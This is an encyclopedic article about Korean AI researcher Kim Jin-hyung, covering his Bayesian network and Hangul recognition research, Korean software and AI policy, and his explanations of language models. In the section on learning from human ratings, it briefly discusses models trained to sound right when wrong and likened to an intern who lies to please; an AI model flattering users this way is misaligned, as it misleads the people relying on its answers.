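# Kim Jin-hyung on artificial intelligence and Korea's software and AI policy

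## Kim Jin-hyung's career and AI research

Kim Jin-hyung (김진형, born 1949) is a South Korean computer scientist and an emeritus professor at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Kim was one of the first people in the country to work on artificial intelligence (AI) and taught the subject at KAIST from 1985 to 2014. Kim then became the first director of the Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi), a government-funded policy institute, before heading the research institute AIRI and later serving as president of Incheon JEI University, a vocational college.

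Kim's views are influential in Korea in large part because of this mix of posts. About 100 researchers trained in Kim's laboratory, and at SPRi the officials who made software policy listened to Kim. The government adopted some of Kim's proposals, including a programme that pays universities to teach coding to students of every subject. But most of Kim's own research predates large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Kim comments on these models as an experienced observer who did not help build them.

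### From KIST to KAIST

Most of the early dates come from a short biography in Kim's own lecture slides, *AGI시대의 도래, 대학교육의 역할을 다시 묻는다* (2026), which discuss the purpose of universities once AI reaches human level. The biography is worded like an encyclopedia entry and appears in the slides because Kim gave it to a chatbot before asking for an acrostic on the name Kim Jin-hyung. Other records confirm the work with Pearl at UCLA, the job at Hughes and the later posts, but the slides are the source for the 1973 start and the number of graduates.

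According to the biography, Kim joined the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) as a software developer in 1973. There was hardly a software industry at the time. In *새로운 패러다임의 변화에 선제적으로 대응하길*, an interview with SPRi's magazine Monthly Software Oriented Society, Kim recalled that computer sellers included programs free with their machines and that, at most, large companies tried to write their own management systems.

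Kim then earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), under Judea Pearl, who later won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on reasoning under uncertainty. Kim's 1983 dissertation was titled CONVINCE, short for "conversational inference consolidation engine". After UCLA, Kim did AI research at Hughes Research Laboratories in Malibu, California, and moved to KAIST in 1985.

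Kim ran an AI laboratory at KAIST for 29 years, producing an average of three or four graduates a year. Kim also served as head of department, dean of the graduate school of software and director of KAIST's Center for AI Research. Kim was in charge of SPRi when it opened in March 2014. By April 2019 Kim was head of AIRI, according to the title page of Kim's slides *인공지능 시대에 대응하는 소프트웨어정책연구소의 역할* (2019). The magazine interview, from about 2022, lists Kim as president of Incheon JEI University.

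### Reasoning with several causes

Much AI research in the early 1980s focused on expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from specialists to problems such as medical diagnosis. These programs have to combine uncertain evidence. Probability theory provides a way to do this, but the direct method needs a probability for every combination of circumstances, and 30 yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations. Most builders used their own scoring rules instead, which did not obey the laws of probability. In 1982, Pearl showed that a program could follow those laws with little computation if its variables formed a tree, in which each variable has a single cause.

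Most events have more than one possible cause. Kim and Pearl illustrated the difficulty this creates in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, presented at a conference in Karlsruhe in August 1983. In their example, a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that the burglar alarm at Holmes's house is sounding. Holmes remembers that an earthquake set it off last time. On the drive home, he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away. A burglary now seems less likely, because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm.

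A tree doesn't represent this story naturally, because its builder would have to combine burglary and earthquake into one variable. People think of the two as separate and use different knowledge to judge each, so Kim and Pearl made them separate causes of the alarm. Every arrow in their network runs from cause to effect, because people find it easier to judge how often a burglary sets off an alarm than how often an alarm is caused by a burglary.

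The method assumes that two causes of the same effect are independent until there is evidence about the effect, after which support for one cause makes the other less likely. It also assumes that two effects of the same cause are independent once the state of the cause is certain. The network can have at most one path between any two variables, so that no piece of evidence is counted twice.

Take a variable A with two causes, B and C. Two kinds of message reach it. From each cause comes a list of probabilities, written π, for the states of that cause in the light of the evidence on its side of the network. From the effects below comes a list written λ, which gives, for each state of A, how probable the evidence below would be if A were in that state. The program then computes its belief in each state *a* of A as

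BEL(a) = α · λ(a) · Σ P(a | b, c) · π(b) · π(c)

where the sum runs over all states of B and C, P(a | b, c) is the probability of *a* given those states, and α scales the results so that they add up to 1. A also has to pass evidence upwards. Its message to B is

λ(b) = α′ · Σ π(c) · λ(a) · P(a | b, c)

with the sum now running over the states of C and A, and α′ another scaling constant. What C contributes therefore reaches B, but only by way of A. Messages down to the effects follow the first formula, except that each leaves out whatever came up from the effect in question. Nothing bounces back along the link on which it arrived. A new piece of evidence spreads outward and stops at the edges of the network, after a number of steps no greater than the longest path across it.

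Suppose B and C each have a probability of 0.1, and A occurs exactly when at least one of them is present. When A is observed, the message to B has the value 1 for "present", because B guarantees A, and 0.1 for "absent", because A must then have come from C. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "present" and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "absent", so the probability of B rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If C is then found to be present, A is certain with or without B, so both values in the message become 1 and the probability of B falls back to 0.1.

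| What is known | Message to B, for "present" | Message to B, for "absent" | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about A | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A occurred | 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| A occurred, C present | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A occurred, C absent | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The top row holds whatever anyone finds out about C. If Holmes had heard of the earthquake before the neighbour called, he would have learned nothing about burglars from it.

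The formulas require a table of P(a | b, c). With ten yes-or-no causes, the table for one effect has 1,024 combinations, far more than an expert could estimate carefully. Kim and Pearl proposed building it from the separate influence of each cause. For example, an alarm stays silent only if every cause fails to trigger it. If a burglary alone triggers it nine times in ten and an earthquake alone half the time, then when both happen the chance of silence is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the chance of an alarm is 0.95. This method would give wrong probabilities where causes interfere with one another, for instance if the earthquake cut the power to the alarm.

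The rule that only one path can connect any two variables is a more serious restriction, since real networks are full of loops. Kim and Pearl suggested dropping the least informative links until no loops remained, which would sacrifice some accuracy. In 1988 the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published an exact method for general networks, although in the worst case it still requires an impractical amount of computation. Researchers now call such models Bayesian networks. The 1983 paper was an early step in their development. Together with Pearl's work from the year before, it made the case that a program could reason by the actual rules of probability with a practical amount of computation.

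### Reading handwritten Korean

At KAIST, Kim worked on pattern recognition, much of it on handwritten Hangul, the Korean alphabet. Hangul letters are grouped into square syllable blocks. For example, 한 ("han") consists of ㅎ (h), ㅏ (a) and ㄴ (n). The modern alphabet allows 11,172 blocks, so a program that stored a pattern for each would need a very large collection of samples. A program that recognises single letters needs only a few dozen patterns, but it has to find where one letter ends and the next begins, which is difficult because people often join letters when they write quickly.

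*Ligature modeling for online cursive script recognition* (1997), by Bong-Kee Sin and Kim, treats recognizing handwriting and dividing it into letters as a single task. The system is "online" because it records the pen's movement as it happens instead of scanning a finished page. It turns the movement into a string of direction codes. A related KAIST paper, *A Unified Network-based Approach for Recognition of Cursive Handwriting in Mixed Languages*, specifies that the string includes movement while the pen is in the air.

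Each letter has its own hidden Markov model, a chain of states that each produce directions with certain probabilities. The states are "hidden" because the program observes only the directions and must infer the states from them. Sin and Kim also modeled the joins between letters, which they called ligatures. A network connects these models in the orders that Korean spelling allows: a first consonant, a ligature, a vowel and, in many syllables, another ligature and a final consonant.

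To read a character, the program searches for the path through the network that best fits the recorded pen movement. It uses dynamic programming, which avoids trying every path by keeping only the best one to each intermediate point. The best overall path identifies the letters and marks where each one ends. On samples from people who wrote as they pleased, the system read up to 93.3% of characters correctly. That was respectable for 1997, but it still meant about one error in every fifteen characters.

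The network approach was easy to extend to several languages. In *A Unified Network-based Approach for Online Recognition of Multi-Lingual Cursive Handwritings*, Lee and Kim connected word models from different languages and added models for the movement between words. Scanned pages needed a different method because they don't record how the pen moved. For these, *Hierarchical random graph representation of handwritten characters* (2000) describes strokes in a bottom layer and the spatial relations between strokes and between parts of characters in the layers above. The program divides the character only after finding the best overall match, which avoids fixing a wrong division at the start.

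Kim returned to Bayesian networks in *Bayesian Network Modeling of Hangul Characters for On-line Handwriting Recognition* (Cho and Kim, 2003), which modelled the relative positions of strokes explicitly. A string of directions records these positions only indirectly, and Hangul depends on them. For example, ㅏ and ㅓ differ in which side of the long stroke the short one is on. The model builds syllables from letters, letters from strokes and strokes from points, and the probable position of each component depends on the positions of others. The system read 95.7% of characters correctly on average, compared with 92.9% for a hidden Markov system, or about 40% fewer errors. The 1997 figure of 93.3% comes from a separate experiment and should not be compared with these results.

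These recognisers are early examples of machine learning, in which a program derives all or part of its method from data instead of following rules written entirely by a programmer. In the 2019 slides, Kim contrasted this with the older, knowledge-based approach, in which developers express what people know in symbols but have difficulty getting that knowledge from them. The UCLA work was closer to the older approach because its probabilities came from experts, while the handwriting systems estimated theirs from samples.

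A neural network is a machine-learning model made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the desired answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across many examples. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. Kim's biography lists neural networks among his research interests, but the Hangul systems worked differently. Their designers defined the parts of a character beforehand and left only the probabilities to training, whereas a deep network forms its own intermediate features from the data. This difference largely explains why deep learning could spread so quickly from one task to another, and why painstakingly built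 models of a single script are no longer used.

### Building a field in Korea

In 1985, the year he moved to KAIST, Kim led the founding of an AI society within Korea's association of computer scientists and became the society's first chair, according to the biography in his slides. AI research gained a better-funded base in 1990 with the Center for AI Research (CAIR) at KAIST. It was the first engineering research centre that the national research foundation supported, and KAIST's first organisation for AI research, according to *연구센터 현황조사*, KAIST's survey of its research centres. Cho Jung-wan was the first director, followed by Kim, Yang Hyun-seung and Choi Key-sun. Choi Ho-jin has led the centre since June 2020.

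In their handwriting research, Lee and Kim listed both CAIR and the computer science department as their address. The centre's work has since changed with the field, and in 2024 it led a project that assembled 11,480 text, image, video and audio test items to check AI systems for 35 kinds of risk.

Kim also worked to connect Korean researchers with colleagues abroad. According to Kim's slides, Kim helped found the Pacific Rim International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and chaired the organising committee for its second meeting, in Seoul in 1992. In 2005 Kim chaired the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition, also in Seoul. Cho and Kim had presented their Hangul model at the 2003 conference in that series, in Edinburgh.

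The biography credits Kim with helping to turn early Korean AI research towards the Korean language and its script. The publications fit that claim, but they cover the work of Kim's own group and provide little evidence of how far other laboratories followed. Focusing on Korean was probably sensible for a small research community, because laboratories in America or Europe had little reason to work on Hangul, and Korean groups had easy access to samples and users.

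Kim also urged students to start software companies. Kim told Monthly Software Oriented Society that those who went into computer games and internet services had room to grow, but others left the industry bitterly disappointed. Kim blamed a society that did not understand software or the software business. Watching them leave convinced Kim that Korea needed proper research on software policy.

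## Software policy and national AI strategy

Kim thought Korean software firms were weak mainly because their customers did not think software was worth paying for. In the 2022 interview in the hundredth issue of SPRi's magazine, he traced this attitude to the free programs of the 1970s. In the early 1980s, personal computers created a worldwide market for packaged software. Some young Koreans tried to enter it, but widespread piracy in Korea discouraged them.

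In Kim's account, the government did these firms more harm than good when it commissioned computer systems for public services. An agency that commissioned a program would take the source code (the text programmers write and can reuse) and the right to resell it, which left the developer with little to offer the next customer. Agencies paid nothing for code that a firm had already written. They also refused to let developers work remotely, so a small firm could not easily spread one team over several projects. Private companies adopted the same practices. Korea boasted of the world's best e-government while some of the firms that built it went bankrupt, and programming became known as a "3D" job, meaning dirty, dangerous and difficult.

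The uneven success of Kim's former students provides some evidence for this explanation. Kim thought that piracy and government contracts had done less harm to those in games and internet services than to those who sold programs. A game company can charge for access to its servers, and a portal earns money from advertising. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a Korean-language portal also had some protection from foreign rivals, while a Korean database program had to compete with Oracle's from the start.

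### Making the state a better customer

Kim wanted the government to use a lot of software and pay properly for it, so that developers would stay in business and agencies would have someone to maintain and improve their systems. Kim Yun-myung, a legal researcher at SPRi, explained in *SW중심사회 구현을 위한 소프트웨어산업진흥법의 개정방안 연구*, a 2015 article on reforming Korea's software law, that a low price does damage for years because maintenance fees depend on the original contract price. If the fee is a fixed percentage, a firm that cuts its bid by 30% to win the work also loses 30% of its maintenance income.

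Kim's other hope was cloud computing, in which customers pay to use a program that runs on the supplier's machines. The supplier keeps the code and can sell the same service to many customers, and there is no copy to pirate. Kim saw this as a chance to solve the industry's problems all at once, without first persuading the whole country that software has value. But it required agencies to accept a standard service instead of a custom program.

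Kim also wanted a permanent institute to study software policy, whose first task would be to convince officials that software mattered. The opportunity came when the government was merging science, technology and communications into a single ministry. Kim persuaded officials of the need for long-term research, but they strongly opposed creating another independent state institute, so they attached the new institute, SPRi, to an agency that carries out policy. Kim still regretted this in 2022. The arrangement was awkward because SPRi studied policies that its parent agency helped to run, and it gave SPRi less standing than the older institutes that later became its rivals.

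### The software-centred society

SPRi's best-known idea was the "software-centred society", which Kim counted among the most memorable achievements of the job. SPRi's August 2014 report *SW중심사회* defined it as a society in which people, firms and government all use software widely, so that life improves and the country becomes more competitive. SPRi compared the combination of fast computers, networks and software with steam power and electricity, which changed every industry that adopted them. On this view, a government that supports only software companies misses most of the benefit.

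SPRi put Korea's use of software at about a third of the level in advanced countries and its share of the world market at 1%. It cited a Samsung Economic Research Institute estimate that closing the gap in use would add more than 16 trillion won to GDP. Piracy was still common. In 2013, 38% of the software in use in Korea was illegal, compared with 18% in the United States and an OECD average of 25%.

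The report has a section on the "dark shadow" of such a society. SPRi expected automation to cause lasting unemployment and cited an estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of American jobs were at high risk within ten to twenty years. Low-paid and less educated workers faced the greatest danger. SPRi also expected global competition to become harsher, as it had for Nokia when Apple changed the phone business. Software faults, hacking and data leaks could harm large numbers of people at once.

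SPRi nevertheless argued that delay would be worse, because countries that fell behind would suffer the unemployment without gaining the new industries. This may be right, but SPRi's recommendations hardly address the people it had just identified as most at risk. They cover wider software use, education, the software industry and a more open culture. They include retraining for programmers and advanced courses for professionals in other fields, but no plan for clerks or factory workers who lose their jobs.

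The government adopted the slogan in July 2014. Choi Yang-hee, the new science minister, declared a software-centred society soon after taking office and published a strategy that involved several ministries. Seo Seok-jin, the ministry's head of software policy, explained the change to the journalist Park Su-ryeon in *기존 산업에는 SW 경쟁력 입히는 정책 펼 것*. Seo said that governments had tried almost every imaginable software policy over 20 or 30 years, but had looked only at the industry's internal problems.

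Seo and Kim agreed on spreading software through the whole economy. Seo was more doubtful about the software industry, and thought Korea was unlikely to produce another Oracle or SAP but had a better chance of adding software to industries in which it was already strong. Seo also doubted that raising the official pay rates for software engineers would help them, and preferred to create good jobs. Kim had little faith in official pay rates either, and the 2019 slides list government intervention in developers' wages among Korea's failed IT policies.

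### What changed in government buying

Some of the reforms Kim favoured predated SPRi. According to Kim Yun-myung, the government decided in 2005 to pay fair prices for software, and in 2007 it began having agencies buy software separately from the rest of a computer project. A 2012 amendment restricted large companies' access to public software contracts to help smaller companies.

That amendment brought small firms more work, but critics said some lacked the skills to do it. Large companies came back as subcontractors to the small firms that had replaced them, and disputes between small firms increased. Kim Yun-myung argued more broadly that the law kept failing companies alive by sharing out public contracts, and did little to promote new kinds of software. He proposed splitting it into one law for public contracts and another for developing the industry. Enforcement was also weak. Parliament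 removed the penalties from a bill on subcontracting.

SPRi's 2014 proposals went further toward the policies Kim favored. The institute wanted agencies to buy finished packages or services instead of commissioning code, and generally to leave intellectual property with the developer. It also suggested that private companies pay for large public systems and recover the money through service fees over a fixed period. Parliament passed a law to promote cloud computing in March 2015, and in 2020 it replaced the old software law with a Software Promotion Act that made it easier for contractors to work away from the customer's premises.

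Kim was proud of his work on purchasing and cloud services, but said in 2022 that neither government nor business properly understood buying software as a service. Later experience with AI supports this. In *AI들의 풍경*, Lee Hong-joo described several public bodies that tried to introduce generative AI in 2024. Security rules made public cloud services hard to use, so most installed small models on their own machines for limited tasks. One body wanted help writing press articles about its policies, but even for this it could not easily use a public service. Its contractor warned that a full system of its own would cost far more than a yearly subscription. Kim had wanted to move the state away from this kind of purchase. The security concerns are real for sensitive data, but they don't justify the same restrictions on a press release.

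### AlphaGo and AIRI

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. SPRi was better prepared than most because Kim Seok-won, Ahn Sung-won and Choo Hyeong-seok (2016) had examined the program in *AlphaGo의 인공지능* in February, after it defeated the European champion 5–0.

Kim Jin-hyung wrote a newspaper column three days before the AlphaGo match, which SPRi's *월간 SW중심사회* (2016) reprinted. Journalists kept asking who would win, but Kim declined to guess, being a beginner at Go who understood AlphaGo's methods but did not know how strong it had become. Kim was certain only that if AlphaGo lost this time, it would win the next, because "time is not on the human side". The column also argued that the "fourth industrial revolution" business leaders were discussing at Davos was really a software revolution, with AI as one of its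 products. Kim expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor but also to produce enough to meet everyone's basic needs, and called for a tight safety net alongside fair and lively markets.

The government responded to the match with a plan to spend 1 trillion won on AI research over five years, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. The total included 80 billion won already set aside for two existing projects. Under the plan, several companies were to set up a research centre near Seoul, which the science ministry called a "pivot" for the country's AI research. IndiaAI's *South Korea* names Samsung, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor and Naver among the partners.

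Kim Seok-won was wary of the new institute. In the same issue of SPRi's magazine, he argued that private researchers should lead while the government provided data and computing power without interfering, like an anonymous benefactor. He wanted the institute to hire researchers on contracts that ended with their projects, and to give its teams real independence. Otherwise, he warned, AlphaGo's legacy in Korea might be one more tax-funded institute. His colleague Ahn Sung-won was more concerned about equipment. Google had used up to 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors for AlphaGo, and Korean researchers had nothing comparable. The government planned to spend 7 billion won by 2019 on a computing system for deep learning.

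The institute opened in 2016 under Kim Jin-hyung and became AIRI. Companies founded it, as Kim Seok-won had wanted, but this made its finances less secure than a state institute's. The ministry had promised to support core research projects once the companies had set the centre up, which is different from guaranteeing its running costs. AIRI does not seem to have become the centre of Korean AI research. BounceWatch's start-up directory entry, *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, lists 14 employees and describes work on financial services and on AI characters that communicate with people. A directory entry is weak evidence, and staff numbers change, but a team of that size could not have played the role the ministry had in mind.

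### Does AI need its own institutions?

Kim considers AI a branch of software, and in the 2022 interview complained that some professors and officials treated it as a separate technology and built separate organisations for it. Kim argued that the same developers make AI and other software, that AI developers need ordinary programming skills as well as knowledge of AI, and that a country needs good computing infrastructure before it can do much with either. Kim made the same argument in the 2019 slides, citing a McKinsey finding that companies often get stuck at the last stage, when software engineers have to turn a model into a working product.

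The slides end with advice to SPRi. Kim wanted its researchers to become "evangelists" for AI who understood the technology well enough to explain its limits too. He advised them to study how AI spreads, how Korea organises research and trains people, and how society could adapt while protecting human and democratic values. Good research, in his view, would help the government avoid policy failures. Kim also proposed that SPRi merge with related institutes and become an AI policy institute.

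Kim objected to separate AI bodies and proposed a merger that would have created one institute, with AI in its name, for both software and AI policy. Instead, several state institutes competed to lead AI policy after AlphaGo, then moved into software policy as well. Kim thought this had greatly weakened SPRi. The state electronics institute ETRI, for example, has its own policy researchers, and *국내 연구기관의 AI R&D 관련 특성과 시사점* (Ko, Yoo and Kim, 2022) surveys AI research at Korean institutes for it. SPRi has kept its name and now also studies AI, including how public bodies use it.

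Kim's argument is convincing on training but weaker on institutions. Students who learn AI without learning to program will struggle to build anything useful. But subjects that share a technology can still need separate government offices, just as most countries have different offices to promote the car industry and test cars. In November 2024 Korea opened an AI Safety Institute in Pangyo, near Seoul. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, told guests that it would develop ways to assess and reduce the risks of AI, according to Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*. An institute that exists to promote software would have reason to do that work less strictly. Large models also depend on chips and electricity more heavily than most software ever did, and these are difficult to manage from a software department.

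Kim was sceptical of Korea's standing in AI too. When a foreign institute ranked the country fifth in the world for 2021, Kim was pleased but thought the ranking was probably too high. At the time, Kim thought internet companies such as Naver and Kakao were doing well with AI because they had data, and Samsung and LG because they had practical problems to apply it to, but that most traditional companies were only beginning. In 2019, Kim had estimated that Korea had roughly 1% of the world's AI specialists.

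Official figures are closer to Kim's view than to the ranking. In *AI 스타트업 육성을 통한 AI 활용 확산방안* (2025), the Ministry of SMEs and Startups placed Korea 12th for the use of AI by small and medium-sized firms. It also counted no Korean AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, and set a target of five by 2027. These figures measure business use, and a country could do better in research. Even so, fifth place overall is hard to reconcile with so little use outside the largest companies.

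### The strategy of 2025 and 2026

President Lee Jae Myung took office in June 2025 aiming to make Korea one of the top three AI powers. He announced plans for more than 100 trillion won of public and private investment and recruited from industry, as Ahn (2025) reported in *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*. Lee nominated Bae Kyung-hoon of LG AI Research as science minister and appointed Ha Jung-woo of Naver to a new post as senior presidential secretary for AI and future planning.

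This is the kind of separate AI structure Kim had warned against three years earlier, but it also meets one of Kim's conditions. In 2019 Kim concluded that Korea's most successful IT policies, those on software education, had worked because they reached beyond the IT ministry and were part of planning for the country's future. A presidential secretary can coordinate ministries, which a small institute attached to an agency could not do.

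The September 2025 list of national tasks includes five on AI. According to Kim Don-jeong's *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (2026), the science ministry has four, which include computing infrastructure, research, training and wider use of AI, and the interior ministry has the fifth, on AI in government. Most of the work is therefore still in one ministry, and much of it is the groundwork that Kim Jin-hyung considered essential, such as data, networks and skilled people.

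Coordination remains a problem. Bizhankook's *Government-led AI Bubble* described worries about a plan to spend nearly 10 trillion won on AI in 2026, with several ministries competing for the same projects and 14 projects exempt from the usual feasibility studies. The planned spending is around fifty times the yearly amount in the 2016 plan, although the two totals may not cover the same things. According to Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026), the 2027 budget plan gives the science ministry 29.6 trillion won for all its work, and AI projects are the most prominent increase.

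Kim had complained about rival policy institutes in particular, but the ministry has also acknowledged that Korea's efforts are scattered. Its *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026), a plan for using AI in scientific research, lists among the country's weaknesses scarce and fragmented data and capabilities spread thinly across institutes and companies. The plan proposes pooling resources around 12 national missions, including ten blockbuster drugs developed with AI, by 2035. The ministry also wants to double Korea's share of the most-cited 1% of scientific papers, from 4.1% in 2023 to 8.2% by 2030.

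The most ambitious project is a contest to build Korean AI models. The government chose five groups of companies in August 2025 and plans to review them every six months and select two winners in 2027. The models are meant to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best. Lee Hong-joo recalled that many researchers had doubts before the contest began. American companies had far more graphics processors and were improving their models faster, so a Korean model might soon fall behind even if it started well. Companies could also adapt the free models that others release, which were getting better. Some researchers would have preferred to spend the money on models for particular industries, on AI that runs inside phones and other devices, or on robots.

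Supporters of a Korean model see it as a matter of national independence. Bae had told parliament that giving up on one would mean "forfeiting national strategic assets". In 2019 Kim had asked for a more basic decision, on whether Korea was pursuing AI as a science or as an industry and which fields suited its strengths. A model slightly behind the best may be worth its cost if the aim is independence, but the case is weaker if the aim is to help Korean firms compete, because they can already use foreign models and many have yet to adopt AI at all.

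## How Kim explains AI and judges its risks

Kim's 374-page book for general readers, *AI 최강의 수업* (roughly "the ultimate class in AI"), came out in November 2020. Like many popular books on AI, it describes surprising things that machines can do, but it also explains the techniques behind them. According to Librairie Coréenne's *AI's Strongest Class*, a bookseller's page with long extracts, the publisher argues that people built these systems, so a reader who knows how they work can predict where they will fall short.

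In the first of the book's three parts, Kim asks what AI is and whether machines can have emotions and a will, behave ethically or surpass humanity. The second covers techniques, from early problem-solving programs to deep learning and its limits. The third is about AI's effects on economies, politics and daily life, including jobs and civic education.

Kim had touched on machine minds a year earlier in *인공지능은 한국에게 기회일까 위협일까?*, a keynote at SPRi's conference in October 2019. He argued that a computer only carries out the computation its algorithm specifies, but people describe this as understanding, thinking or even creating. One could say something similar of a brain, whose cells only follow the laws of chemistry, so the argument doesn't prove that a machine could never understand or want anything. It is more useful as a warning about language, because a sentence like "The computer refused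 the loan" leaves out the people who chose the computer's data and goal.

In the book, Kim illustrates the ethics of AI with a self-driving car that has three passengers and can't avoid an accident. It can swerve and kill three people crossing the road, or hit an obstacle and injure the passengers. Kim expects most people to prefer injuring the passengers but doubts that they would buy a car built to make that choice. He then varies the case, with one pedestrian instead of three, pedestrians who crossed on a red light, or boys in the car and old people on the road. He is left unsure whether any algorithm could settle all such cases in advance.

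Surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016 support Kim's guess about buyers. People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred not to ride in one. This is a reason for one rule for all manufacturers, although the same people disliked the idea. Critics of these puzzles reply that a real car can almost never predict the outcome of each option, and that braking early matters much more.

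Kim discusses deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's, as one of AI's harms. His examples include Barack Obama making an outrageous statement and Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, apparently drunk. The best-known Pelosi clip was real footage that someone had slowed down, so a detector built for AI images would probably have missed it.

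Kim is less careful about AI's limits when he discusses the future. He repeats Ray Kurzweil's prediction that brains will be linked to AI after 2030, and suggests that this would make people all-powerful. He also repeats a forecast that machines would take over 80% of doctors' work within ten years. Both claims went well beyond what the techniques of 2020 could support.

### How a chatbot produces a sentence

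The book appeared two years before ChatGPT. In the March 2026 slides on universities, Kim explains large language models, starting with how a program can represent the meaning of a word. Most readers can fill the gap in "The ripe red ___ on the tree is delicious" because they know which words usually appear together. A language model uses the same patterns. During training, it turns each word into a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists.

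A network called a transformer then works on these lists. Its attention mechanism lets each word take in information from other words in the text, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan". After many layers of this, the network gives every word *w* in its vocabulary a score z for how well it would fit next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

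P(w) = exp(z_w / T) / Σ exp(z_v / T)

The sum runs over all words *v* in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. If only three words were possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 would give them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, the first word would rise to 87%. The program picks a word by chance, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can produce different answers. Kim illustrates this with a question he asked in 2023, 2025 and 2026, though the models also changed over that time.

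A language model calculates how likely a word is to come next, whereas the 1983 program from Kim's research with Pearl calculated how likely it was that a burglar had entered the house. The model's probabilities reflect the truth only to the extent that people tend to write true things.

Kim also thinks that language models have learned logic and cause and effect from their training text. Pearl was sceptical of deep learning on this point. He told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that its achievements amounted to curve fitting, which can find that two things go together without showing which causes the other. Language models can partly get around this because much text states causes outright. But unless a model can also run experiments, it can learn that earthquakes set off alarms only if someone has already found this out and written it down.

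### Abilities that appear with scale

Kim considers emergence very important. This is when a model that passes a certain size gains abilities that nobody programmed. He compares it to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and borrows the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different". In one example, Kim told a chatbot that abc(12345) = 15 and abc(34) = 7. It couldn't interpret this at first, but after a few more examples it gave abc(34567) = 25, the sum of the digits. It also worked out that a second function gave the sum of the digits minus one.

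Exchanges like this show that a model can pick up a rule during a conversation, but finding out whether the ability appeared suddenly would require trying the same puzzle on models of different sizes. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, which makes steady progress look sudden. If a model adding numbers gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If its accuracy per digit rises to 80% and then 95%, the share of correct answers rises to 33% and then 77%.

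According to Kim, step-by-step reasoning usually appears in networks with more than 100 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Developers have since taught far smaller models to reason this way by training them on the output of larger ones. More importantly, Kim says that new abilities are hard to predict, which is hard to reconcile with the publisher's promise that readers who understood the techniques could foresee the limits.

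### Learning from human ratings

Early versions of GPT were poor at conversation. In Kim's examples, one replied that his leg had two eyes and that Queen Elizabeth was president of the United States in 1600. To improve a raw model, developers first train it to imitate good answers that people have written. People then rank several of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. Kim says that Meta used about 100,000 written examples and a million ranked answers, and that OpenAI relied on workers in Kenya who earned two dollars an hour in poor conditions.

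Kim describes this as putting ethics and social values into the model by hand. But the reward model learns what raters like, and raters can't check every fact and may prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one. The process can therefore teach a model to sound right even when it is wrong. Kim comes close to making this point when he likens a chatbot to a well-read intern who sometimes lies to please you. The model's values also depend on whoever wrote the raters' instructions, which matters to Koreans who use American models.

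### Can developers get rid of hallucination?

In May 2023, Google's chatbot Bard described Kim as a pioneer of Korean AI who had taught many of the country's researchers, then wrongly added that he had died in December 2022. This kind of error is hard to spot because much of the answer was right and a date of death looks natural in the biography of someone born in 1949.

Kim regards hallucination as a structural limit of generative AI. A model must compress vast knowledge into a finite number of parameters, so it keeps patterns and loses particular facts. Its training data contain errors and gaps, and it has no built-in way to check a statement. But it must still produce a next word, so it fills the gaps with something plausible. Kim distinguishes invented facts from distortions of a document the user supplied and from bad reasoning about correct facts.

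In another of his examples, Kim asked ChatGPT whether 3.9 or 3.11 was larger, and it answered 3.11. It wrote a correct program for comparing two numbers, but predicted that the program would return 3.11. When asked to run the program, it reported the result as 3.9, described this as unexpected and repeated that 3.11 was larger. Running code is a standard way to correct arithmetic mistakes, but it did not correct this one. Yet ChatGPT correctly ranked 0.9 above 0.11. One possible explanation is that 3.11 comes after 3.9 in software versions and numbered headings.

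Kim raises the same problem for web searches, whose results may contradict what a model learned in training. When he asked the chatbots what happens then, ChatGPT replied that it gives more weight to its training, while Gemini said that good system design can make a model follow the evidence. These replies are weak evidence of how the models work, because a chatbot's description of its own workings may be a hallucination.

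Kim thinks developers can't eliminate hallucination, so he recommends managing it. A system can look up relevant documents before it answers, which helps with missing facts but doesn't stop a model from distorting what it finds. Several models can also check one another's answers. Kim rightly prefers models with different training data for this, since models trained on the same text may make the same mistakes. He also suggests a temperature close to zero, which makes answers more consistent, but if the most probable answer is false, the model will give it almost every time.

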